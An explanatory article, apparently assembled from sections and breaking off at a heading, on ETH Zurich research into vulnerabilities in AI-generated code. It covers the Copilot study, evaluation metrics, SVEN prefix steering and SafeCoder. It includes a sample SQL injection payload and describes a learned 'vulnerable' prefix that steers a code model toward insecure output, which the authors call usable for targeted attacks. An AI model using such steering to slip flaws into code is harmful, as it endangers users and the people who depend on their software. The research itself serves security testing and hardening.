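# Security of AI-generated code in ETH Zurich research

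## How vulnerabilities in generated code are classified and counted

Programmers use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write anything from single lines of code to whole applications. Code that works can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal other people's passwords. Since 2023, a group around the computer scientist Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, has studied how often models write vulnerable code, how training can reduce this, and how an attacker could increase it.

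The group is the SRI Lab (Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems). Its first paper on the subject, *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), presented SVEN, a small add-on that steers a model towards secure or insecure code. Jingxuan He later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, which became a regular partner, and Mark Vero and Niels Mündler took leading roles in the later papers. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a test that attacks generated web applications, had co-authors from Berkeley, the company LogicStar.ai and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University where Vechev also has a position. The security company Snyk joined through Maximilian Baader, a co-author of both BaxBench and its automated successor, *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026).

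### An example: SQL injection

Many web applications keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a function has to store a message that a user has typed into a form. A model might write the following Python, a shortened version of an example from He and Vechev:

```python
query = "INSERT INTO messages VALUES ('" + user + "', '" + text + "')"
cursor.execute(query)
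```

The first line glues the user's text into the command. If a user named eve types `hello`, the database receives `VALUES ('eve', 'hello')` and stores one row. But eve can also type this:

```
hello'), ('admin', 'Send your password to eve
```

The quotation mark after `hello` now ends the text early, and the database reads what follows as part of the command. It stores two messages, and the second appears to come from the administrator. With other queries the same trick lets an attacker read or delete data. The repair is a parameterised query:

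```python
cursor.execute("INSERT INTO messages VALUES (%s, %s)", (user, text))
```

Here the command contains only placeholders, and the program passes the values separately. The database library treats whatever eve types as text to store. Both versions handle `hello` correctly, so a developer who tries a few ordinary messages will see no difference unless one contains an apostrophe, which usually makes the first version fail with an error.

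### The catalogue of weaknesses

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Version 5.0 lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each entry describes a type of mistake, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). A specific vulnerability in a specific product gets its own record in a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

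MITRE's annual Top 25 uses both lists, scoring each CWE by the number of CVE records traced to it and their average severity. MITRE compiled the 2025 edition from 39,080 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays an attacker's input in a way that lets it run as a script in other visitors' browsers. Researchers who test language models tend to choose the weaknesses they test for from this list.

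CWE entries nest and overlap, which makes them awkward to count. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) describe a short C program that asks how many items a shopping list should have and reserves memory for that many without checking the number. The mistake is improper input validation (CWE-20), but it also fits the narrower entries CWE-1284 and CWE-789, and arguably uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). A negative number also triggers an integer wraparound (CWE-190). Because of such overlap, Vero and colleagues call the number of CWEs in a benchmark an imperfect indicator of its coverage, and they chose 13 non-overlapping CWEs for their own benchmark.

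### The Copilot study

The ETH work builds on a study of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview of it in the summer of 2021. Pearce and colleagues, at New York University and the University of Calgary, wrote 89 incomplete programs, called scenarios, and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. They discarded completions that did not compile and checked the rest for the one weakness the scenario targeted. They used CodeQL, GitHub's own static analyser, where possible and checked the other completions by hand. CodeQL searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it.

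| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 CWEs from the Top 25, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) |
| Variations on one SQL injection prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Hardware descriptions in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |

About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, but the rate varied widely by language and type of vulnerability. In the first part, half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. Of the programs that could have contained a cross-site scripting vulnerability, 19% did. The rate was 60% for path traversal, where a crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder.

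The 40% figure describes risky tasks, not everything Copilot wrote, because Pearce and colleagues designed every scenario so that a naive answer could contain the weakness being tested. But their marking was lenient. They counted a program as safe if Copilot built a dangerous SQL string but stopped before sending it to the database, or if the program's only flaws were ones they weren't testing for.

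He and Vechev adapted these scenarios, keeping the 25 completions and CodeQL but leaving out the cases that need human judgement. Their main test model, the openly available CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters, produced secure code 59.1% of the time, about as bad as Copilot. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, the newest from August 2026. In every family, the latest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did, but the gap between working code and working, secure code had not closed in any of them.

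### Why models repeat public flaws

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, which for Copilot included public code from GitHub. Given a prompt, it produces a likely continuation. This training objective does not reward security, so if programmers commonly skip a safety check, the model is likely to skip it too. In one C scenario, all 24 of Copilot's programs used a block of memory without checking that the system had granted it. Copilot also often hashed passwords with MD5, a method once considered secure, which Pearce and colleagues attributed to old code that still uses it.

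They did not measure how common each flaw is on GitHub, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. It does fit the results of their experiment with one SQL injection prompt, in which Copilot followed the style of the code already in the file. The unmodified prompt gave 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. When the file already contained another database function, written safely, 0 out of 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with 17 out of 18 when that function was itself vulnerable. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment did not help (10 out of 25). The samples are small, but the difference between 0 and 17 is hard to attribute to chance.

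### Static analysis and exploits

Static analysis takes little effort because an analyser can check fragments of code without running them, and one rule serves any number of tests. CodeQL's rule for the memory mistake above, for instance, reports every place where a program uses a pointer that may be null. But the results can be inaccurate. CodeQL cannot reliably determine the length of arrays, and some weaknesses depend on facts outside the source code, such as which uploaded files an application should treat as dangerous. Rules also have to be written for each language and framework. He and Vechev found errors in two of CodeQL's official queries, one that missed a real flaw and one that raised a false alarm.

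Static analysers can miss many vulnerabilities. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on Copilot's output in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%. False alarms lower a model's security score and misses raise it, so static analysis can make a model look either less or more secure than it is.

An alternative to static analysis is an end-to-end exploit, a script that starts the generated application, sends it malicious input and checks for an observable harmful effect. To test for path traversal, for example, the script can put a random string in a file that users should not be able to reach, then request that file through the application. If the application returns the string, it is vulnerable, whatever language it is written in. This method is laborious because someone has to write exploits for each kind of application.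 An exploit also tests only some of the paths through a program, whereas static analysis can in principle cover all of them.

A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program may still be vulnerable even if every exploit fails. Exploit results therefore give only an upper bound on how many programs are secure. If a set of exploits breaks 15 of 60 working programs, at most 45 are secure, and better exploits can only lower that number. The true number can be much lower than the bound. When von Arx and colleagues had a language model write new exploits for the BaxBench applications and tested them on the same programs, the new exploits marked more than twice as many as insecure as the experts' exploits had. However, among 2,227 working programs, they missed 164 that the experts' exploits had broken.

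The bound holds only if the exploits are sound. Von Arx and colleagues found one unsound exploit among the 71 that the model wrote. They also judged that exploits for resource exhaustion, which try to overload the server, were often spurious in both sets, because the specifications did not define how much load an application must handle. They left that weakness out of their main results.

### Three rates

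The papers report their results as one of three easily confused percentages. For example, a model might generate 100 programs, of which 90 are valid, meaning they compile and do not duplicate one another. A static analyser finds the targeted weakness in 27 of those 90. Separately, 60 of the 100 pass functional tests, which check that the program does what the task asked, and exploits succeed against 15 of those 60.

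| Rate | Programs counted | Out of | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security rate | Valid programs in which the analyser finds no instance of the targeted weakness | All valid programs | 63/90 = 70% |
| Correct-and-secure rate | Programs that pass the functional tests and resist every exploit tried | All generated programs | 45/100 = 45% |
| Secure share of correct programs | Programs that pass the functional tests and resist every exploit tried | Programs that pass the functional tests | 45/60 = 75% |

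He and Vechev use the security rate. The correct-and-secure rate appears as sec_pass@1 in the work of Vero and colleagues and as FuncSec in that of Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, who call the secure share of correct programs SecRatio. A simple identity links the two exploit-based rates:

correct-and-secure rate = correctness rate × secure share of correct programs

In the example, 0.45 = 0.60 × 0.75. The number of correct programs cancels out, so the identity holds whenever at least one program is correct. It is useful because a change to a model can raise one factor while lowering the other. For example, security training might reduce the number of correct programs from 60 to 50 out of 100, with 45 of those 50 secure. The share of correct programs that are secure would rise from 75% to 90%, but a user would still get 45 programs out of 100 that are both correct and secure.

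Wang and colleagues trained four models to reason about security before writing code. On BaxBench, the secure share rose by 23.3 points on average, while the correct-and-secure rate rose by 2.3. A gap this large means that either few programs worked before training or fewer worked after it.

More fundamentally, the security rate ignores whether a program works. An empty program compiles and contains no weakness, so a model that wrote one for every task would have a security rate of 100% and a correct-and-secure rate of zero. Its secure share of correct programs would be undefined, because it would have no correct programs. Pearce and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. If a task called for deleting a database record and Copilot updated one instead, the mistake did not affect the score. He and Vechev did test correctness, but on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. A good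 HumanEval score shows that the model can still program, but not whether the programs that CodeQL passed did what their prompts asked.

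## Steering a code model with learned prefixes (SVEN)

He and Vechev built SVEN to change how often a code model writes vulnerable programs without changing the model's weights. They worked mainly with CodeGen, an open family of models that continue code from left to right. In tests on nine common CWEs, a small learned prefix in front of the prompt raised the security rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen from 59.1% to 92.3%. A second prefix, trained to make the code less secure, lowered the rate from 59.1% to 36.8%.

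### Controlled code generation

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole program x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The model writes a program by sampling one token at a time from these distributions. Secure and vulnerable continuations often both have substantial probability, so the same prompt can produce a parameterised SQL query on one attempt and a query built by concatenating strings on the next.

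He and Vechev call their task controlled code generation. It adds a condition c, which is either "secure" or "vulnerable":

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The model should favour the parameterised query when c is "secure" and the string when c is "vulnerable". Under either setting, the program should still do what the prompt asks, which rules out empty programs.

A vulnerability detector takes a finished program and judges whether it is vulnerable, while a repair tool takes a vulnerable program and returns a fixed one. A model trained only to continue code would have to learn either task from scratch, which He and Vechev say takes a larger training set. With controlled generation, the model still continues code, and the method changes the probabilities of continuations it could already produce.

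SVEN also acts earlier than a filter, because it changes what the model writes. In February 2023 GitHub added a system to Copilot that blocks insecure coding patterns. GitHub described it only briefly, in a blog post, and He and Vechev inferred that it probably checks code after the model has generated it. At the time it covered three CWEs: SQL injection, path traversal and hard-coded credentials. A developer could use SVEN and such a filter together.

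A developer who wants safer code always keeps c at "secure". The "vulnerable" setting is for adversarial testing, in which a model's makers check how far someone could push it towards unsafe code and which weaknesses they could make it produce. An attacker could also use this setting to do harm.

### How a prefix steers a frozen model

CodeGen is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Each layer computes vectors for every token, and a token's vectors from all layers together form its hidden state. When the model processes a new token, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the hidden states of all earlier tokens, so text at the top of a file can influence everything below it.

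An ordinary prompt also steers a model by changing the context before the next word. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives the example of putting "Barack" in front of a gap, which makes "Obama" a much more probable next word. Li and Liang wanted to find a helpful context through training. This is hard to do with words, because training makes many tiny adjustments to numbers and no word is very slightly different from "secure". Their method instead places a few extra hidden states before the first real token and adjusts the numbers in them directly, at every layer, while the model's weights stay frozen.

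Li and Liang compare these extra positions to "virtual tokens". The model can attend to them as it would to words, but they don't correspond to any word in its vocabulary, so training has more freedom than it would with a written prompt. A prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model did about as well at turning tables into sentences as fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Prefixes did somewhat worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles, but better on average when training data was scarce. This is useful for security, where verified examples are hard to find.

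SVEN uses two prefixes, one for each value of c. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, each is eight virtual tokens long. The prefixes add about 2.5 million parameters to the model, an increase of about 0.1%.

To harden the model, a user loads the secure prefix as the model's initial hidden states and then prompts it as usual. The hidden states of all prompt and generated tokens then depend partly on the prefix. The user doesn't have to name a weakness, because one prefix covers all nine CWEs. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, and a user who needs only the secure prefix can delete the other prefix.

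### Training on the part of the code that changed

He and Vechev trained the prefixes on security fixes from GitHub. Each fix provides a pair of programs, a vulnerable one from before the fix and a secure one from after it. One of their examples is a cross-site scripting flaw. Slightly simplified, the vulnerable version looks like this:

```python
async def html_content(self):
    content = await self.content
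    return markdown(content)
```

The function fetches some text, converts it from Markdown (a simple formatting notation) to HTML, and returns it for display on a web page. If an attacker wrote the text and put a script in it, the script ends up in the page. The fix changes the second line:

```python
    content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The `escape` function replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as text and doesn't run.

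Everything else in the two programs is identical. He and Vechev observed that, across their dataset, the code that a fix changes determines whether the program is secure, and the rest is neutral. They therefore wanted the prefixes to learn about security only from the changed code, and the model to behave as before on the unchanged code.

To separate the two, they gave each training program a mask, which is a list with one entry per token. The entry is 1 if the token belongs to the changed code and 0 if it doesn't. They considered three ways of deciding what counts as changed:

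- A program-level mask marks every token, so it makes no distinction at all.
- A line-level mask marks every token in a modified line.
- A character-level mask marks only the characters that differ between the two versions.

The character-level mask is the most precise. In the secure version above, it marks `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket but leaves out `content =`, which appears in both versions and is unrelated to security. However, it fails on the vulnerable version because this fix only adds characters. Nothing in the old program counts as changed, so its mask is all zeros and the vulnerable prefix would learn nothing from it.

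SVEN uses character-level masks for secure programs and line-level masks for vulnerable ones. In the example, the vulnerable program's mask covers the whole line `content = await self.content`. Some tokens in that line carry no information about security, but the mask also captures `await`, where the vulnerable program uses the raw text directly and the secure one calls `escape` first.

### The three losses

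Training adjusts the prefixes to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the desired ones. SVEN's loss has three parts. Below, m_t is the mask entry for token x_t, c is the program's own label, ¬c is the opposite label, and every probability is also conditional on the preceding tokens:

```
L_LM = − Σ m_t · log P(x_t | c)

L_CT = − Σ m_t · log [ P(x_t | c) / ( P(x_t | c) + P(x_t | ¬c) ) ]

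L_KL =   Σ (1 − m_t) · KL( P(· | c) ‖ P(·) )
```

The language-modelling loss, L_LM, is the usual training loss for language models, computed only on the changed code. It falls when the prefix that matches the program's label makes the changed tokens more probable. For the secure version of the example, it trains the secure prefix to raise the probability of `markupsafe.escape`.

The contrastive loss, L_CT, compares the probabilities that the two prefixes give the same token, and it falls as the matching prefix's share of their sum rises. For the secure version, this trains the model to generate the call to `escape` with the secure prefix and to avoid it with the vulnerable one.

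If the secure prefix gives the token `markupsafe` in the secure program a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2, the language-modelling loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51, using natural logarithms. The secure prefix's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the contrastive loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29. The table compares this with two other cases. Its last column gives the contrastive loss multiplied by 4, the weight He and Vechev gave it.

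| Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix | L_LM | L_CT | L_LM + 4 × L_CT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 1.66 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.81 | 0.29 | 3.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 3.28 |

When both probabilities are ten times smaller, the contrastive loss stays the same because it depends only on their ratio. The language-modelling loss rises to 2.81, because with the secure prefix the model now gives `markupsafe` a probability of 0.06 and writes something else 94% of the time. When both prefixes give the token a probability of 0.6, the language-modelling loss is as low as in the first case, but the contrastive loss rises because the model is now just as likely to write the safe code with the vulnerable prefix.

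The third part, L_KL, applies to the unchanged code. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the model's next-token distribution with and without the prefix. If the original model gives two possible tokens 0.5 each and the prefix moves them to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005. If the prefix moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.37. Large shifts therefore add much more to the loss than small ones, so training keeps the prefix from greatly changing the model's predictions for code unrelated to security, such as the line that calls `markdown` in the example.

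The total is a weighted sum:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, He and Vechev set w_CT to 4 and w_KL to 1.6. The masks apply either the first two losses or the KL loss to each token, so the KL loss never conflicts with the other two on the same token. Training both prefixes took about an hour on two A100 graphics processors.

### The data: 803 pairs checked by hand

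The method assumes that the changed code is a security fix, but public datasets of fixes often include other changes. He and Vechev started from three of these datasets. CrossVul and Big-Vul draw on CVE records and contain mostly C and C++ code. VUDENC covers Python and comes from a keyword search of commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes.

The keyword search produced many false hits. VUDENC lists one commit as a fix for path traversal because its message contains words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changes a directory name. The datasets built on CVE records contain real fixes, but these are often mixed with other edits. For example, one commit fixes a vulnerability and also tidies up a function, and a prefix trained on it would associate the tidying with security. Other fixes make sense in only one project, such as a bounds check that calls a function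 specific to the network tool tcpdump.

He and Vechev inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs, or 1,606 programs, each of them a single function. They split the programs almost evenly between Python (760) and C or C++ (846), and set aside about a tenth for validation. They chose CWEs that were in MITRE's Top 25, had more than 40 usable fixes, and allowed automatic testing. Nine qualified. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal are among them, along with OS command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a command to the operating system. The other five come mainly from C and C++:

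- Out-of-bounds read and out-of-bounds write: the program reads or writes memory beyond the limits of an array.
- Null pointer dereference: the program uses a pointer that doesn't point to any memory, for example because it never checked that a request for memory had succeeded.
- Use after free: the program uses memory it has already given back.
- Integer overflow: a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

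### How the prefixes changed CodeGen's output

The tests used 18 of the scenarios adapted from the Copilot study, two for each of the nine CWEs. For each scenario, the model generated 25 completions, and CodeQL checked the valid ones. He and Vechev repeated this 10 times with different random seeds, for a total of 4,500 completions per model.

The figures of 59.1%, 92.3% and 36.8% are averages over the 18 scenarios. The table breaks them down by CWE. Each rate in the table is a rounded average for two scenarios, calculated from He and Vechev's program counts.

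| Weakness | Pairs in the dataset | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 204 | 81% | 100% | 1% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 145 | 81% | 100% | 59% |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 106 | 15% | 97% | 5% |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 78 | 15% | 70% | 2% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 64 | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 57 | 78% | 95% | 20% |
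| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 56 | 67% | 89% | 69% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 50 | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 43 | 79% | 90% | 86% |

The largest gains came where the repair is a short, standard piece of code. For cross-site scripting, the plain model put a user's name straight into a web page in most of its programs, while with the secure prefix it wrote `escape(username)` almost every time. Fifty pairs of cross-site scripting fixes were enough to raise the share of secure programs from 20% to 99%. For path traversal, the plain model often joined a folder name and a user's file name with `os.path.join`, which is unsafe. With the prefix it switched to `safe_join`, which raises an error if the result falls outside the folder.

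Null pointer bugs were harder to prevent. In one scenario, none of CodeGen's programs checked whether memory allocation had succeeded, an omission also seen in Copilot's code. The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs to just under half. In the other scenario, it raised the share from 29% to 93%, and some programs also checked whether reading the input had succeeded, which the prompt didn't call for.

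In one scenario, a use-after-free test, the secure prefix lowered the security rate from 91% to 80%. The vulnerable prefix also lowered it to about 80%, so the two prefixes did not have opposite effects in this scenario.

The vulnerable prefix had a narrower effect. It lowered the security rate to 20% or less for five CWEs: SQL injection, OS command injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting and null pointer dereference. It lowered the rate moderately for out-of-bounds reads and had little effect on the other three memory and arithmetic errors. For integer overflow, the code was slightly more secure than with no prefix. He and Vechev concluded that an attacker could use the prefix for targeted attacks on those five CWEs.

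Results for the other CodeGen sizes were similar. At 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters, the plain models had security rates of about 60%, and the secure prefix raised both above 85%. The vulnerable prefix lowered the plain models' rates by 23.5 and 25.3 points, respectively. These figures are for a sampling temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, the secure prefix reached 100% in 16 of the 18 scenarios. Low temperature helps when the prefix has made the secure continuation the most probable one. The plain model's overall rate hardly changed with temperature, because at low temperature it becomes consistently secure in some scenarios and consistently vulnerable in others.

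He and Vechev also repeated the experiment in which Copilot had followed the style of the surrounding code. It uses 17 versions of one SQL injection prompt, with changes such as misspellings, a different author name, or an extra database function written safely or unsafely. CodeGen's security rate varied across the versions, as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, it was 100% for every version, even the one with an unsafe function already in the file, and with the vulnerable prefix it never rose above 1.6%. He and Vechev explain that a prefix gives a stronger signal than small changes to the text.

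The test prompts were written by hand for the Copilot study and the training data came from GitHub, so the prefixes can't have memorised the answers. However, He and Vechev translated three test scenarios from C into Python, two for OS command injection and one for path traversal, because most of their training pairs for those CWEs were in Python. This made the test prompts more like the training data, so the results for these three scenarios show how SVEN performs in a language it has examples for. Its gains were less consistent on weakness types that were absent from training.

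Removing duplicates also means that the security rate measures the share of distinct valid programs that are secure, not how often a developer would get secure code. In one out-of-bounds read scenario, the plain model's 25 completions contained on average only about five distinct valid programs. If 20 of the 25 completions were the same secure program and the other five were different vulnerable ones, the security rate would be 1 in 6, although a developer who asked once would have an 80% chance of getting secure code. The rate could just as easily overstate that chance.

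### What happened to working code

He and Vechev measured functional correctness on HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems with unit tests. They reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. With either prefix, all three sizes of CodeGen scored close to the original models, and slightly lower in some cases. They judged these reductions acceptable given the gain in security.

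The researchers also trained prefixes for two other models, InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.3 billion). Both can fill gaps in the middle of a file as well as write code from left to right.

| Model | Prefix | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InCoder | None | 15.7 | 27.9 | 40.7 |
| InCoder | Secure | 16.8 | 27.2 | 40.0 |
| InCoder | Vulnerable | 14.3 | 28.3 | 41.1 |
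| SantaCoder | None | 13.8 | 24.4 | 33.7 |
| SantaCoder | Secure | 13.2 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| SantaCoder | Vulnerable | 14.1 | 22.2 | 29.8 |

InCoder lost almost nothing, while SantaCoder lost up to 1.6 points with the secure prefix and up to 3.9 with the vulnerable one. The prefixes also steered security in both models, although He and Vechev dropped three C and C++ CWEs from the security test because SantaCoder's C code often failed to compile.

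HumanEval problems are short exercises that rarely involve databases, web pages or files, so most of them give the prefix little to change. The prefix can therefore alter how other programs behave without affecting the score. In one scenario, the model has to convert decimal numbers to text. The plain model often reserved 10 characters for a number that can take up to 47. With the secure prefix, it tended to print only three decimal places. This satisfies the prompt, which doesn't specify how many decimals to keep, but neither CodeQL nor HumanEval would detect the change in behaviour. *CoGate* (2026) notes that researchers outside ETH later found that prefix tuning reduces functional correctness.

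### Which parts of the method mattered

The simplest alternative to a learned prefix is a written one. He and Vechev put the comment "The following code is secure" or "The following code is vulnerable" before the prompt, but this gave them no control over security. Asking for a secure version in a comment didn't help in the Copilot study either. They then fine-tuned the entire model on their dataset with these comments attached. The comments still had no effect, and the model lost its ability to write working code. The dataset was evidently large enough to train a small prefix but not to retrain a whole model this way.

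Among the masking options, program-level masks, which treat all code alike, gave the weakest control over security. Line-level and character-level masks did better, and the mixture of the two did best. This supports the idea that a fix is informative only where it changes the code. Earlier work on steering language models, for instance towards a friendlier tone, applied its losses to the whole text. That makes sense for tone, which can show in every sentence, but less so for a vulnerability such as a missing call to `escape`, which affects a single line.

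He and Vechev then varied the loss weights to see how security traded off against correctness. Raising w_CT from 0.25 to 4 strengthened control over security, and the model still wrote working code. Above 4, security control remained good, but the prefix began to disturb the rest of the program. When the KL weight was too low, HumanEval scores fell, and when it was above 1.6, the prefixed model stayed so close to the original that the prefix could no longer steer security well. The range of weights that achieves both goals varies by model. InCoder and SantaCoder needed a KL weight of 3.2, twice the value for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen.

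The last comparison tested the effect of manual checking. He and Vechev trained prefixes on all the unfiltered program pairs from commits in the three source datasets. This gave them 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many as in the manually checked set, and training took about 19 times as long. The resulting prefixes were worse at both steering security and preserving correctness. This is probably because the masks treat every changed line as relevant to security. When a commit mostly renames things, for example, the contrastive loss trains the two prefixes to favor different names.

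He and Vechev concluded that the quality of training data should come before its quantity. Their comparison supports this for SVEN, but they trained on the larger dataset with settings chosen for the smaller one. Other settings, or a method more tolerant of noise, might still be able to use noisy data.

### Limits and later steering methods

He and Vechev acknowledge several limits. SVEN learned from nine CWEs in Python and C or C++, and it doesn't reliably improve code outside that range. Extending it requires more checked fixes, and checking by hand is slow, so they suggest looking for ways to automate the collection. The KL loss protects functional correctness only indirectly. It keeps token probabilities close to the original ones, but a single wrong token can break a program, and training never runs the code. Finally, the prefix is the same for every prompt, whether the task involves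 a database or a sorting algorithm.

SVEN is also limited in practice because training a prefix requires access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own prefix. The company behind a closed model could train one, but its customers could not, because they can only send the model text.

All these models were small and date from 2022 and 2023. They completed code and were not trained to follow instructions. InCoder solved about one HumanEval problem in six on the first attempt. The rise from 59.1% to 92.3% is therefore weak evidence of how secure a 2026 model's code is, or how much a prefix would improve it.

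SVEN showed that a very small addition to a model could greatly change the security of its code. A prefix trained on 50 pairs of cross-site scripting fixes can hardly teach a model what cross-site scripting is, and He and Vechev thought that the training benefits from the model's existing grasp of code. More recent work on other models suggests the same. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations (the vectors passed from layer to layer) of models such as Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these activations differ between secure and insecure code, often even while the model is writing the insecure version.

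Wendlinger and colleagues used this difference to steer without training. They ran a model on pairs of secure and insecure code, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the insecure average from the secure one to get a vector v that points towards secure code. During generation, they added α · v to the activations at one layer, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers towards insecure code. One vector can therefore steer in both directions, for which SVEN uses two prefixes. Because the activations interact in complicated ways, adding the vector can also affect whether the code runs, so they had to measure that separately.

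*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) addresses this side effect by steering towards both security and correctness. It applies a separate adjustment for each goal to selected attention heads, the components of a layer that carry out attention. Unlike SVEN's examples, its 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs came from Llama 3.1 8B itself. Across five vulnerability types, the method cut the vulnerability rate by 26.9% on average and improved functional correctness by 7.5%. It outperformed prompting and fine-tuning on both measures, and the results suggest that steering can make code more secure without making it less correct.

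SVEN's dataset has stayed in use longer than its prefixes. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 710 of its pairs, and test scenarios for the same nine CWEs, to study model editing, which changes a small, selected part of a model's weights. They tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1. Editing often improved the security rate by 15–25% over the unedited model, and the fastest method took less than two minutes even for the 8-billion-parameter model. But the edited models solved fewer HumanEval problems, and Sun and colleagues had to add a second round of training, on functional code, to offset this.

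## Hardening during instruction tuning (SafeCoder), and how outsiders retested both methods

He and Vechev built SVEN for models that only continue code. By 2024, many programmers were typing requests to chat models such as ChatGPT. A chat model starts as the same kind of next-token predictor. Its developers then train it on pairs of instructions and desired answers so that it does what people ask. This stage is called instruction tuning.

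Ordinary instruction tuning does little for security. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and measured security rates between 55% and 63%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for code without vulnerabilities raised the rates by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Naming and describing the exact weakness under test raised them by 3 to 8 points, but users seldom know in advance which weakness to name.

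A developer could apply SVEN's losses to a finished chat model, but they would partly work against each other. One part of the loss moves the model away from the original, which writes insecure code, while the KL loss keeps it close to the original. The two parts apply to different tokens but adjust the same weights. Hardening could also damage more abilities in a chat model than in a completion model, because a chat model has to answer ordinary questions as well as write code.

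SafeCoder, proposed by He and colleagues, moves the security training into instruction tuning, when there is no finished chat model to stay close to. In the same run, the model learns to be helpful from ordinary examples and to write safer code from security examples.

### Training on triples

Each security example is a triple: an instruction, a secure program that carries it out, and an unsafe program that does the same job. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is an encryption method whose strength depends on the length of the key. The secure program, slightly simplified, is this:

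```python
from Cryptodome.PublicKey import RSA

def generate_key():
    return RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

The unsafe program is identical except that it sets `bits=1024`. The recommended minimum is 2048, and a shorter key counts as inadequate encryption strength (CWE-326).

He and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions, telling it to describe briefly what both programs do and to leave out anything about security. The model being tuned therefore learns to choose a key length of 2048 even when the request doesn't specify one, which is how most people would phrase it.

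As in SVEN, masks restrict the training to the code that differs between the two programs. In this example that is a single number. On average the changes make up about 9% of a program's tokens. Two losses apply to them, where i is the instruction, m_t is the mask entry for a token, and every probability is again conditional on the preceding tokens:

```
L_sec = − Σ m_t · log P(x_t | i)            on the secure program

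L_vul = − Σ m_t · log [ 1 − P(x_t | i) ]    on the unsafe program
```

The first loss is the same language-modelling loss as in SVEN. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the unsafe tokens become less probable. Suppose the model gives `1024` a probability of 0.7 and `2048` a probability of 0.2. The first loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the second is −log(1 − 0.7) = 1.20. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.85, the losses drop to 0.16 and 0.11. The unlikelihood loss alone would not be enough, because it would fall just as much if the model switched from `1024` to `512`, which is also unsafe.

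SVEN's contrastive loss also penalised unsafe code, but by comparing two prefixes. SafeCoder trains a single model with no insecure counterpart for comparison, so He and colleagues needed a loss that uses only that model's probabilities.

### Mixing in ordinary data

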